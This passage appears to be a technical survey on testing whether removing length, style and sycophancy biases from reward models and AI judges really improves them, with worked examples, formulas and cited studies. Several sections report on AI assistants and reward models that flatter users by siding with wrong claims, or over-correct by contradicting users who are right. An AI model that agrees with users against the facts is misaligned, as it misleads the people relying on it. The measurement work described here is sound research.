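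RM-Bench includes a model with a clear overall style penalty. Liu and colleagues found that SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. It trailed Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 31.5 points on Easy but by only 7.1 on Normal, so most of the Easy gap came from how it treated style.

### Balancing the test set

A tester who can't find or make enough matched pairs can instead balance the aligned and conflicting pairs. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions. One of its four tasks uses human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, drawn from a set in which annotators had picked the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons. An automatic check now blocks a release if a rule based on length predicts the labels better than a fixed limit allows.

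The strictest limit would make exactly half the pairs aligned. Always picking the longer response would then score 50%, and removing the invented judge's bonus would make it more accurate.

But balancing doesn't correct the labels. In the earlier example with 60 aligned and 40 conflicting pairs, annotators had mislabelled ten of the aligned ones. Randomly dropping 20 aligned pairs would balance the set but leave about seven of those mistakes. A perfect judge would score about 92%, while a judge that shared all the annotators' mistakes would still score 100%.

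Length balancing can also introduce a new confound. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of their benchmark, a length-balancing step replaced the length confound with a difficulty confound. This could happen if annotators chose the shorter answer only when it was clearly better. The conflicting pairs would then be easier than the aligned ones, so a judge with no length bonus would score higher on them and appear to penalise length.

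Response order is much easier to balance than length, because swapping two responses leaves their text unchanged, whereas equalising their lengths means choosing different pairs or rewriting the text. *JudgeSense* presents every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%.

### Checking the rewrites

Removing Markdown is fairly safe, but summarising is not. In the chat part of RM-Bench, GPT-4o's summaries shortened the incorrect responses from an average of 406 tokens to 40. If the inserted error concerned a minor detail, the summary could easily leave it out, and the benchmark would then label an accurate response incorrect.

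Both judges, the original and the debiased one, are scored on the same faulty pairs, so comparing their scores removes some of the problem. But the faulty pairs still make a real loss look smaller. If a fifth of the matched pairs no longer differed in correctness, a loss of five points on the rest would appear as a loss of about four points overall.

Sun and colleagues checked 50 of their 500 pairs by hand and found that none had changed in content. The true rate of content changes could still be as high as about 6%, or 30 pairs in the full set. A tester who uses several kinds of rewrite should check a sample of each, with a larger sample for summaries. The people checking should confirm that the incorrect response still contains its error and that the correct one is still correct. Some edits, such as turning a table into a paragraph, change how useful a response is without changing its facts,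 so people may need to rate the edited versions.

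## Deciding whether the labels or the debiased model are right

The whole drop in accuracy comes from the disputed pairs, where the original and debiased judges pick different winners. To find out which judge is right about these pairs, the tester needs independent labels, meaning labels for the same task that the target feature could not have influenced.

For example, removing the length bonus from the invented judge with a content signal of 0.3 and a length bonus of 0.676 changes its verdict on about 236 of every 1,000 pairs. The benchmark's labels match the original verdict on 55% of those pairs, which produces the 2.5-point drop.

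Suppose the labels are biased as in the first invented example, where the longer response is better half the time but annotators wrongly choose it in 20% of the pairs where it is worse. Correct labels would then agree with the debiased judge on 56% of the disputed pairs, and its accuracy would rise by 2.8 points. If the annotators were right, correct labels would still agree with the original judge on 55% of the disputed pairs.

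Relabeling all 236 disputed pairs would give an estimate of how often the debiased judge is right on them, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. That is usually enough to tell these two cases apart, but often not enough to show that the debiased judge is right more than half the time. For an 80% chance of showing that, the tester would need about 550 disputed pairs, which would require a test set of about 2,300.

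### Where independent labels can come from

Checkable answers are the cheapest source of labels. If a maths problem has a known solution or a program has tests, a computer can label thousands of responses at almost no cost. The main limitation is that a check on the final number doesn't assess the explanation, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check.

For open-ended questions, experts can verify the claims in each response. In the Moon example, an expert would find the false statement that the hurried annotator missed halfway down the long answer. This checking is slow, especially for long responses. The scoring rule can also reintroduce a length bias. Long responses make more claims, so counting errors penalises length and counting correct claims rewards it. The tester should therefore choose the rule before anyone sees the judges' verdicts.

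Experts have preferences too, such as the liking for jargon in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical example. What they know about the study may also influence their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied whether reward models favour vague answers to questions about language research. Because the questions needed specialist knowledge, three of the paper's authors labelled the 100 pairs, and they knew that the study treated vagueness as a fault.

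The most general option is to have new annotators relabel the disputed pairs. They should see the responses in random order and should not know the original label, either judge's verdict or the purpose of the study. For other features, including length, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid online annotators $1.00 per judgement, or about $15 an hour, and collected three judgements for each pair. At $3 a pair, relabelling the 236 disputed pairs would cost about $700, compared with $3,000 for the full test set.

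Blinding doesn't stop new annotators from liking long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their annotators to justify each choice in writing, which at least discourages skimming. Asking annotators to look up the facts would help more, but it would also be more expensive.

Three judgements may also be too few to settle a single pair. In the length study, 89 pairs had a clear majority winner, and the reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three annotators agreed on only 14 of them (16%). Annotators choosing at random between the two responses and a tie would have been unanimous in 14% of pairs with a clear majority. The votes were not random overall, because the majority preferred the shorter version about two thirds of the time. But many individual labels could easily have been different, so new annotation is more useful for estimating how often each judge is right than for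 deciding who is right about a particular pair.

A language model would cost less than a human annotator but is unlikely to be independent. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and the models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

Asking a language model a narrower question is safer. After removing reward models' bias against answers that express uncertainty, *One Bias After Another* took responses on which the original and debiased models disagreed and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each one expressed. The ratings were higher for the responses that the debiased models preferred. This confirmed that the method had its intended effect, but not that the new choices were better.

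### An experiment with two sets of labels

Fairness researchers faced the same problem several years ago. Their methods are meant to stop a model's predictions from depending on a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. They often found that fairer models were less accurate, but they usually measured accuracy on labels that could have the same bias as the training labels.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) ran the clearest test of this explanation in *ABCFair*. Each of the 856 student records in their dataset had two labels, a person's prediction of how the student would do at school and the student's actual result. They trained models on the predictions, applied several fairness methods at different strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

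As fairness increased, the models became less accurate on the biased labels, which were people's predictions, but more accurate on actual outcomes. Methods that did better on the labels did worse on the outcomes, so anyone choosing a method by its accuracy on the labels would have tended to choose a poor one.

The dataset is small, and Defrance and colleagues point out that the actual outcomes are less biased than the expected ones but not free of bias, since discrimination can affect students' performance as well as people's expectations of it. They also note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare.

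They found that how much fairness limits lowered a model's score on biased labels depended heavily on the method. In a much larger test on US census data, which had only one set of labels, they measured how often a model scored a random positive case above a random negative one. The ordinary model did so 81.2% of the time. One fairness method stayed at that level under every limit they tried, while another fell to between 65.1% and 71.1%, partly because it was designed for yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Both methods used the same labels, so biased labels alone can't explain the second method's loss.

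### Why the trade-off can disappear

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2020), Dutta, Wei and colleagues had already given a theoretical argument for such a result. They assume the available data measure ability less precisely in one group than in another.

For example, suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, and test scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among both qualified and unqualified applicants in each group. In group A, unqualified applicants average 1 and qualified ones average 4. In group B, the averages are 1 and 3, because the test measures this group less well. The most accurate cut-off for each group is halfway between its two averages. These cut-offs reject 6.7% of qualified applicants in group A and 15.9% in group B.

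Dutta and colleagues use a definition of fairness that requires these two rates to be equal. An employer could equalize them by raising group A's cut-off from 2.5 to 3, but that would raise group A's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. Lowering group B's cut-off instead would raise group B's error rate. If the test measured group B as accurately as group A, the most accurate cut-offs would already meet this definition.

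To measure how well the data separate qualified from unqualified applicants, they use a quantity called Chernoff information. If the two score distributions are $P_0$ and $P_1$, it is

$$C(P_0,P_1) = -\min_{0<u<1} \log \sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u}P_1(x)^u.$$

For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $d$ apart, this equals $d^2/8$, or about 1.13 for group A and 0.5 for group B. They prove that when the groups differ in this way, making the most accurate classifier fair must reduce a measure of accuracy for at least one group.

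Their main theorem is that if a fair classifier is less accurate than possible on the given data, there are always ideal distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. These distributions need not describe the real world. Similarly, someone defending a debiased reward model can always imagine labels that agree with all its rankings. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that debiasing made the model worse, but only real, independent labels can show whether the model improved.

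Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, studied wrong labels directly. They assume that whether a label is wrong depends only on the true label and the person's group. The corresponding assumption for preference pairs is that annotators wrongly choose the longer response in a fixed fraction $e$ of the pairs where the shorter one is better. If a judge can tell from the content that the longer response is better with probability $q$, then the probability that the label favours the longer response is

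$$q + e(1-q).$$

To agree with the labels as often as possible, the judge should choose the longer response whenever this exceeds 50%, which means whenever

$$q > \frac{0.5-e}{1-e}.$$

With $e = 0.2$, the threshold is 37.5%. A judge is right most often with a threshold of 50%. The two judges disagree only when $q$ is between 37.5% and 50%, so the shorter response is better in 50% to 62.5% of the disputed pairs. This is why even perfect labels favoured the debiased judge by only 56% to 44% in the invented example.

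Annotators are probably more likely to be swayed by length when two responses are close in quality, which would break the assumption. Favier and colleagues also found that, even under their assumptions, making a model score perfectly on a fairness measure does not always recover the fair distribution. A reward model's scores could likewise become uncorrelated with length because the debiasing method changed its rankings of the wrong pairs.

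### What carries over to reward models

More recent fairness research also trains models on biased labels and tests them on clean ones. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added known biases to only the training and validation data of seven datasets. In some experiments they removed members of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed a chosen share of that group's positive labels to negative. They found that underrepresentation in the training data did less harm than researchers usually assume. Wrong labels did more harm, especially when combined with proxies, which are other features that reveal the protected attribute.

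A developer of reward models can copy this design using pairs whose labels can be checked. The developer would switch the label in, say, 20% of the training pairs where the shorter response is correct, then train a model and debias it. Testing the debiased model on clean labels would show whether the method recovers the correct preferences. If it does, testing the model on similarly altered labels would show how large a drop to expect. Here too, a reward model that no longer uses length directly may still favour proxies for it, such as headings and lists, which tend to appear in longer responses.

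The analogy with fairness is limited, though. A school eventually records how a student did, but often no such record exists of which of two answers was better. Dutta and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct and the features are biased. This assumption fits a reward model that uses length as a proxy for quality better than one that learned its annotators' bias from the labels. Finally, a fairness method removes the influence of an attribute that should not affect the decision at all, whereas an answer's length can be a good reason to prefer it.

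### When length is part of quality

A longer answer may contain more useful information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They estimate it using conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

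One experiment tested whether an AI judge rewards length alone. GPT-4 answered questions under different instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared those answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost more often than it won. Padding an answer with broad, unrelated details also lowered its win rate. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. So this judge, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, was responding to more than the number of words.

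They also asked people to make some of these comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each kind of answer won. The length-corrected column uses a common statistical correction to estimate what the AI judge would prefer if length had no effect. For the last column, GPT-4 wrote new reference answers in five length ranges, and people compared each answer with a reference from the same range.

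| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | AI judge | AI judge, length-corrected | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The correction moved the AI judge further from people's choices in all three rows. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable. But length may also have swayed people. If it did, the corrected judge could be closer to the truth than they were, and measuring its agreement with them can't show whether it is.

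The last column, where the reference had a similar length, helps a little. Each win rate moved about halfway towards 50%, so roughly half of people's preference for detailed answers went away with the difference in length. That half could be a bias towards length or a reasonable preference for more information. Some of the remaining half could also be due to length, because each range was 200 words wide and a concise answer could still be compared with a reference several times as long.

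Hu and colleagues also scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average scores and the concise ones the lowest. They call this length bias, but they also say that a detailed answer can deserve a higher score because it contains more information. A tester could isolate a bias towards length by using repeated or padded answers instead. An ideal debiased judge would stop rewarding repetition and padding but still reward detail the user wants.

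What the user wants depends on the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer with several hundred words on context and the nature of offence, while people preferred a much shorter one. If the user asked for a full explanation of a medical procedure, the longer answer would be better. Agreeing with the user can also be appropriate, because users are often right.

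### Sorting prompts without seeing the labels

To find out whether debiasing harmed the judge on prompts that call for detail, the tester has to identify those prompts. Sorting them by whether the longer response won, as Bu and colleagues did, doesn't work because it relies on the labels, which are in doubt.

Even a small influence from the labels can create a false pattern. Suppose the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs, and the prompt has no effect on which response wins. Someone who has seen the winners then sorts the prompts, and judges that the prompt called for detail in 70% of the pairs where the longer response won but only 30% of those where the shorter one won. The longer response now wins in 78% of the 54 pairs in the "detail" group, but only 39% of the other 46.

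Now suppose we remove the invented judge's length bonus, and this affects its accuracy on aligned and conflicting pairs the same way in both groups.

| Group of prompts | With the bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted as calling for detail | 72.8% | 61.8% |
| All others | 54.2% | 61.8% |

The way the prompts were sorted produced the entire apparent effect of debiasing, an 11-point drop where length matters and a gain of almost 8 points elsewhere. The pattern is therefore not evidence of over-correction, even though it looks like strong evidence.

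Language models can make the same mistake if they see the labels. When Bharadwaj and colleagues prepared training data, they had GPT-4o decide whether each prompt asked for a list. The same instruction included both responses, marked as chosen and rejected, and GPT-4o had to say whether each was a list. It could therefore have inferred what the user wanted from the format of the chosen response. The paper doesn't show that it did, but an audit should show the sorter only the prompt to avoid this risk.

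Two people can separately sort the prompts into three groups: those that need a detailed answer, those that need a short one, and those that could go either way. They can then compare results before anyone sees the judges' scores. If accuracy on aligned pairs falls mainly on prompts that need detail, the judge has probably over-corrected. If it falls about as much on prompts that need a short answer, the drop is more likely due to removing the bias, since people have little reason to prefer the longer response there. Some groups may have pairs that are easier to judge, so the tester should also compare the original judge's accuracy on each group.

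### Using people's preferences as the target

Debiasing methods often aim for a feature bonus of zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare a reward model's preferences with how often people prefer the response with more of the feature when two responses otherwise have the same content.

To make such pairs, they had GPT-4o write an answer, lengthen it without changing anything else, and then shorten the lengthened version. They compared the last two versions, so that GPT-4o had rewritten both, and measured how often people and reward models preferred the longer one. A judge that ignored length and saw no other difference would choose it about half the time.

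People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on new pairs in which GPT-4o had added length, jargon or vagueness to the losing response. This lowered the models' preference for the longer version to 45.2%. Although that is below 50%, the models still favoured length too much compared with people. With only 89 pairs, the 45.2% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

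The same training lowered the models' preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% for people. It lowered RewardBench scores by only about 0.9% on average, so removing much of a bias need not lower the score much. But RewardBench is a coarse measure, according to the paper, and the RM-Bench results for harmless requests showed that a large drop on a small group of prompts can fail to show up in an overall score.

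The reward models chose the version with more lists and other structure 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, so training them toward 50% would have made them less like people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues applied their training to structure alone, the models' preference for structured answers fell by ten points. Their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although a rise of that size could be chance. This type of training always marks the response with more of the feature as the rejected one, so nothing in it stops the models' preference from falling below the human rate.

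A judge can match the human rate and still often disagree with people on individual pairs. One that chose the longer version at random in 33.7% of pairs would match the rate exactly but disagree with people about 45% of the time. The tester should therefore also check how often the judge and people choose the same response. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models on length alone, disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The near-random votes on individual pairs may have made an improvement hard to detect.

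The human rate also depends on the rewrites. In the paper's example, a short sentence about exercise becomes a long one in much heavier prose, with a recommended 30 minutes a day and a point about stress hormones added. People who rejected such a version may have disliked the writing rather than the length, so the rate is weak evidence of how people judge longer answers that explain more.

Controlled rewrites can still help distinguish a preference for a feature from a preference for the answers that contain it. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. In the rewrites, where the content was meant to stay the same, people preferred the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Perhaps jargon often appeared in better answers, and people chose them despite it. The two sets of labels came from different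 people and different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a preference in the training labels isn't always a preference for the feature itself.

### Keeping correctness fixed

*One Bias After Another* uses maths problems to avoid relying on human preferences. For each problem, a language model wrote up to 100 solutions, and the researchers selected a correct one and an incorrect one. The model also rewrote the correct solution at greater length. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the lengthened correct ones 477.

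They measured how often a reward model preferred each correct version to the incorrect one. If only correctness affects its preferences, the two rates should be equal. A higher rate for the lengthened version indicates a bias towards length, and a lower rate indicates a penalty for length. This is a better test than checking whether scores correlate with length, because longer responses may also be better ones in ordinary data.

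All five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* had a length bias, but its direction varied. An older model was close to chance when the solutions had similar lengths but preferred the lengthened correct solution at a high rate, so its apparent skill on those pairs came mostly from their length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short incorrect solution to a long correct one. The paper suggests that their developers over-corrected when they selected training data to remove the old preference for length. Debiasing a recent model may therefore mean removing a penalty on length, so a tester should check the direction of the bias first.

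The paper's own method works inside the reward model. It averages the internal activations for long correct solutions and for short correct ones, and takes the difference as the direction that represents length. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the activation for a new response, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which removes the part of the activation that lies along $p$. This narrowed the gap between the two rates without lowering accuracy on the original solutions.

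The method's effect on other responses shows why a correlation can mislead. On RewardBench 2, the method reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067 in the older model, but raised it from 0.267 to 0.305 in Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. Someone looking only at that correlation would conclude that the method had made a length bias worse in Skywork-Llama-8B. The authors instead interpret the rise as the partial removal of a penalty.

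Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The only test was whether the loss was smaller than five points, which is a wide margin for a method meant to do no harm. Each reward model also chose among 64 solutions to new maths problems, and the average share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Both changes are small, but the second was measured against labels that, at least for this kind of task, could not have been influenced by anyone's preference for length.

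## Testing the removal of sycophantic agreement

Sycophancy means favouring what the user wants to hear over what is accurate. It is harder to test for than length because a program can count words, but a person or a language model has to judge which of two responses agrees more with the user. Someone must also decide whether the user is right, because a good response should agree with a correct claim.

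People often differ on how sycophantic a response is. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two researchers rated the sycophancy of 100 responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other, and their combined ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with a language model's. If rating errors leave each of two equal groups with 15% of pairs that belong in the other, a 20-point gap in accuracy between the groups will appear as 14 points.

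Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also grade the user's claim. Their grader, a language model, labels the claim as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, among other options. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Agreement counts as a fault only if the claim needed correction. The grader's verdict matched the majority view of three authors on 275 of 299 responses, after the three had discussed the cases they disagreed on.

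### Four groups of test pairs

The pairs can be split into four groups by whether the user is right or wrong and whether the labelled winner is the response that agrees with the user more or less. Pairs in which the user makes no claim, or both responses agree equally, should be kept separate, as length-matched pairs are in a test for length bias. Pairs with contested claims, where neither side is clearly correct, should also be kept separate.

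In an invented set of 1,000 response pairs, annotators often chose the response that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong. The table shows how often three judges match the annotators' labels: the original judge, one without its bias towards agreement, and one that has learned to prefer responses that contradict the user.

| User | Labelled winner | Pairs | Original | Bias removed | Contradicts |
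|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | agrees | 400 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Right | disagrees | 50 | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong | agrees | 300 | 80% | 45% | 30% |
| Wrong | disagrees | 250 | 44% | 70% | 84% |
| All | | 1,000 | 73.0% | 69.0% | 57.5% |

Removing the bias lowers overall accuracy by four points. When the user is wrong, the judge loses 105 correct answers on pairs whose label rewards agreement and gains 65 on pairs whose label rewards correction. Its accuracy doesn't change when the user is right. Sorting the pairs by agreement alone would show only that accuracy on aligned pairs fell from 85.7% to 70.7%, which could equally have happened because the judge rejected correct agreement.

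The contradicting judge also loses accuracy where the user is wrong and the label favors agreement. But its accuracy falls from 90% to 60% where the user is right and the label favors agreement, and this drop identifies it as contradicting.

Once someone has checked the claims, the tester can also ignore the labels and count how often each judge prefers the response that takes the correct side.

| The judge prefers a response that | Original | Bias removed | Contradicts |
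|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with a user who is right | 87% | 87% | 57% |
| corrects a user who is wrong | 31% | 62% | 76% |

The contradicting judge would rank first on a test in which every user is wrong. The response that takes the correct side is not always better, since a correction can be rude or contain other mistakes, but a large fall in the first row needs an explanation.

A small drop in accuracy on questions where the user is right may be harmless. If the original judge gave every agreeing response the same bonus, that bonus helped it choose the right answer on these questions, and it will get some of them wrong once the bonus is removed. To test whether this explains the drop, the tester can ask each question in three versions, in which the user suggests the right answer, a wrong answer, or nothing. The two responses should state only the right answer and the wrong one, so that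 the same pair can be used in all three versions. Suppose a judge prefers the right answer 90% of the time when the user suggests it and 60% of the time when the user suggests the wrong one. By the signal detection formulas, the judge has an agreement bonus of 0.51 in z-score units and should score about 78% when the user suggests nothing. After debiasing, a neutral judge would score about 78% on all three versions. A judge that contradicts users would score lower when the user is right than when the user is wrong.

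### What the labels reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants were sycophantic and that people and preference models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses. Later papers often repeated this explanation without testing whether sycophancy came from earlier stages of training.

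Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the labels directly in three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared four responses at a time, and the researchers split these comparisons into pairs. The table covers only conversations in which the user made a claim. The last column gives aligned pairs as a share of all pairs that aren't ties.

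| Dataset | Pairs | Winner agrees more | Equal | Winner agrees less | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

So labels favour agreement only modestly, and hardly at all in Community Alignment. Two other language models used as graders gave gaps in the same direction. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because a more agreeable response may also be longer or better written.

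Much of this preference is also legitimate. For four kinds of claim, the next table shows how often the winner agreed more minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
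| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the gap is about four times as large for valid claims as for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's largest gap in the table is instead for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement does the most damage. That figure may be imprecise, since the analysis included any group with more than 100 pairs. With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±13 points, which would still exclude zero.

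The gap also varied with the stakes of the claim. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The gap was also larger when users seemed less open to disagreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer flattery. They add that correct labels can still teach a model to favor agreement. If most users in the training data are right, the model may learn that responses agreeing with the user are preferred, and apply this even when the user is wrong. Removing this bias should raise accuracy on examples where the user is wrong, if the test labels for those examples are correct.

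### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in language models rather than in labels. They tested three open models after each stage of training: pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text; supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers; and preference training, which trains it on preference pairs.

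Three benchmarks measure sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation in personal advice, among other things. Each table cell shows the sycophancy scores after pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training.

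| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Perez | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was only +0.3 points. The large rises on Perez and ELEPHANT came earlier, during fine-tuning.

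These results come from trained models, so they are weak evidence about whether the preference labels were biased. A model that already sides with the user 92% of the time has little room to become more sycophantic, whatever the labels reward. But the results do suggest that a reward model may also inherit a tendency to favour agreement from the fine-tuned language model it is built on. If the test labels don't share that bias, removing it would raise the score.

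### How large a drop shared labels can explain

On pairs that differ in agreement, removing a uniform agreement bonus can lower accuracy by at most the aligned share minus 50%, as with length. When ties are included, the limit is half the gap between the "agrees more" and "agrees less" columns, which is 5.3 points for HH-RLHF, 4.3 for Chatbot Arena and less than 1 for Community Alignment.

Those limits apply only to examples in which the user makes a claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset. If they took all 50,000 from HH-RLHF, about 36% of them contained a claim, which lowers the limit for the whole dataset to 1.9 points. The limit for length was about 8 points on Zhao and colleagues' test set, which also came from Anthropic's data. The aligned shares are almost the same, but the limit for length is higher because nearly every pair differs in length,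 while far fewer differ in agreement.

A judge that favours agreement only for certain claims can lose more on those claims, up to 11.7 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. On a general benchmark with labels like these, however, the labels' shared bias alone is unlikely to explain a five-point drop after sycophancy is removed. The removal more likely damaged the judge's other abilities or gave it a new tendency to contradict users.

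The risk may be higher when an AI judge supplies the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause the problem, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. A tester should still read the instructions given to an AI judge before trusting its labels.

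### Correcting labels on ordinary responses

Min and colleagues tested debiasing on ordinary responses from Anthropic's data. They trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs, after switching 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. They then tried to find the harmful labels with influence functions, which estimate how each training pair affects the loss on a chosen set of validation pairs. For a training pair $d_i$, the influence is

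$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i),$$

where $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on that pair, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the validation pairs, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the influence is positive, giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss, so its label may be wrong.

Min and colleagues' main validation set, Less Sycophantic, had 171 conflicting pairs, in which the labelled winner was the less sycophantic response. Their second set, More Sycophantic, had 150 aligned pairs. They switched the labels of the training pairs with the highest influence and retrained the model. The last two columns come from the signal detection formulas.

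| Training labels | Aligned | Conflicting | Content sensitivity | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.17% switched to favour sycophancy | 74.0% | 55.6% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Same, then 6.26% switched by influence | 68.0% | 71.9% | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Original human labels | 74.0% | 62.6% | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The correction removed the bonus, and combined accuracy on the two sets rose from 64% to 70%. But the same 171 conflicting pairs were used to compute the influence scores and to measure the improvement, so the 16-point gain on those pairs is probably an overestimate. The corrected model got nine fewer of the 150 aligned pairs right, which could be chance if the two models disagreed on more than about 20 of them.

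Slightly fewer than half of the pairs that differed in sycophancy were aligned, which is consistent with no preference for sycophancy in the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found a clear preference for agreement in HH-RLHF. The two studies used different samples and measures, and Min and colleagues did not restrict their sample to conversations with a claim.

Neither validation set separates users who are right from users who are wrong. This is a problem in one of Min and colleagues' examples, where a user asks whether it is okay to leave the vanilla extract out of a chocolate cake. The response labelled as the winner says vanilla is essential, while the loser says leaving it out is fine. The method ranked this pair among the most helpful training pairs for reducing sycophancy, but a chocolate cake doesn't need vanilla, so the label rewards contradicting a user who was right.

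Min and colleagues also used the method on the original labels. Four people, two of them authors, judged which response was more helpful without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the label on 55 of the 100 pairs that the method flagged most strongly for sycophancy, compared with 33 of 100 random pairs. The method finds doubtful labels, but the annotators judged overall helpfulness, so their verdicts don't show that sycophancy caused the mistakes.

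### Adding an agreeing phrase

Several papers add a fixed phrase to some responses so that no one has to judge agreement. Researchers can then control exactly how often the phrase appears in the labelled winner.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) used factual questions in which the user suggests a right or wrong answer but admits to being unsure. The labelled winner always gives the correct answer. In training, they added "Yes, you are right." to the winner in 80% of the pairs where the user was right, and to the loser in 20% of the pairs where the user was wrong. In testing, they lowered the first rate in steps from 80% to 10% and raised the second to match, so that the phrase went from appearing mostly with correct answers to appearing mostly with wrong ones.

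Their method, CARD, learns two sets of internal variables from each response. Training penalises any statistical dependence between one set and the presence of the phrase, and the reward model uses only that set. This could remove useful information, because the phrase appears far more often with correct answers than with wrong ones in training.

To measure such a loss, Ng and colleagues compared each model with one trained on data without the added phrase. CARD stayed within 0.05 of this clean model's performance at every test setting, while an ordinary reward model was sometimes more than 0.15 away. At CARD's worst setting, it scored 63%, compared with 47% for the ordinary model and 49% for random scoring. The clean model is a useful reference because it shows how well a judge can do without having learned the shortcut. The difference should be reported as positive or negative, though,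 because a biased judge can beat the clean model when the phrase still predicts the label.

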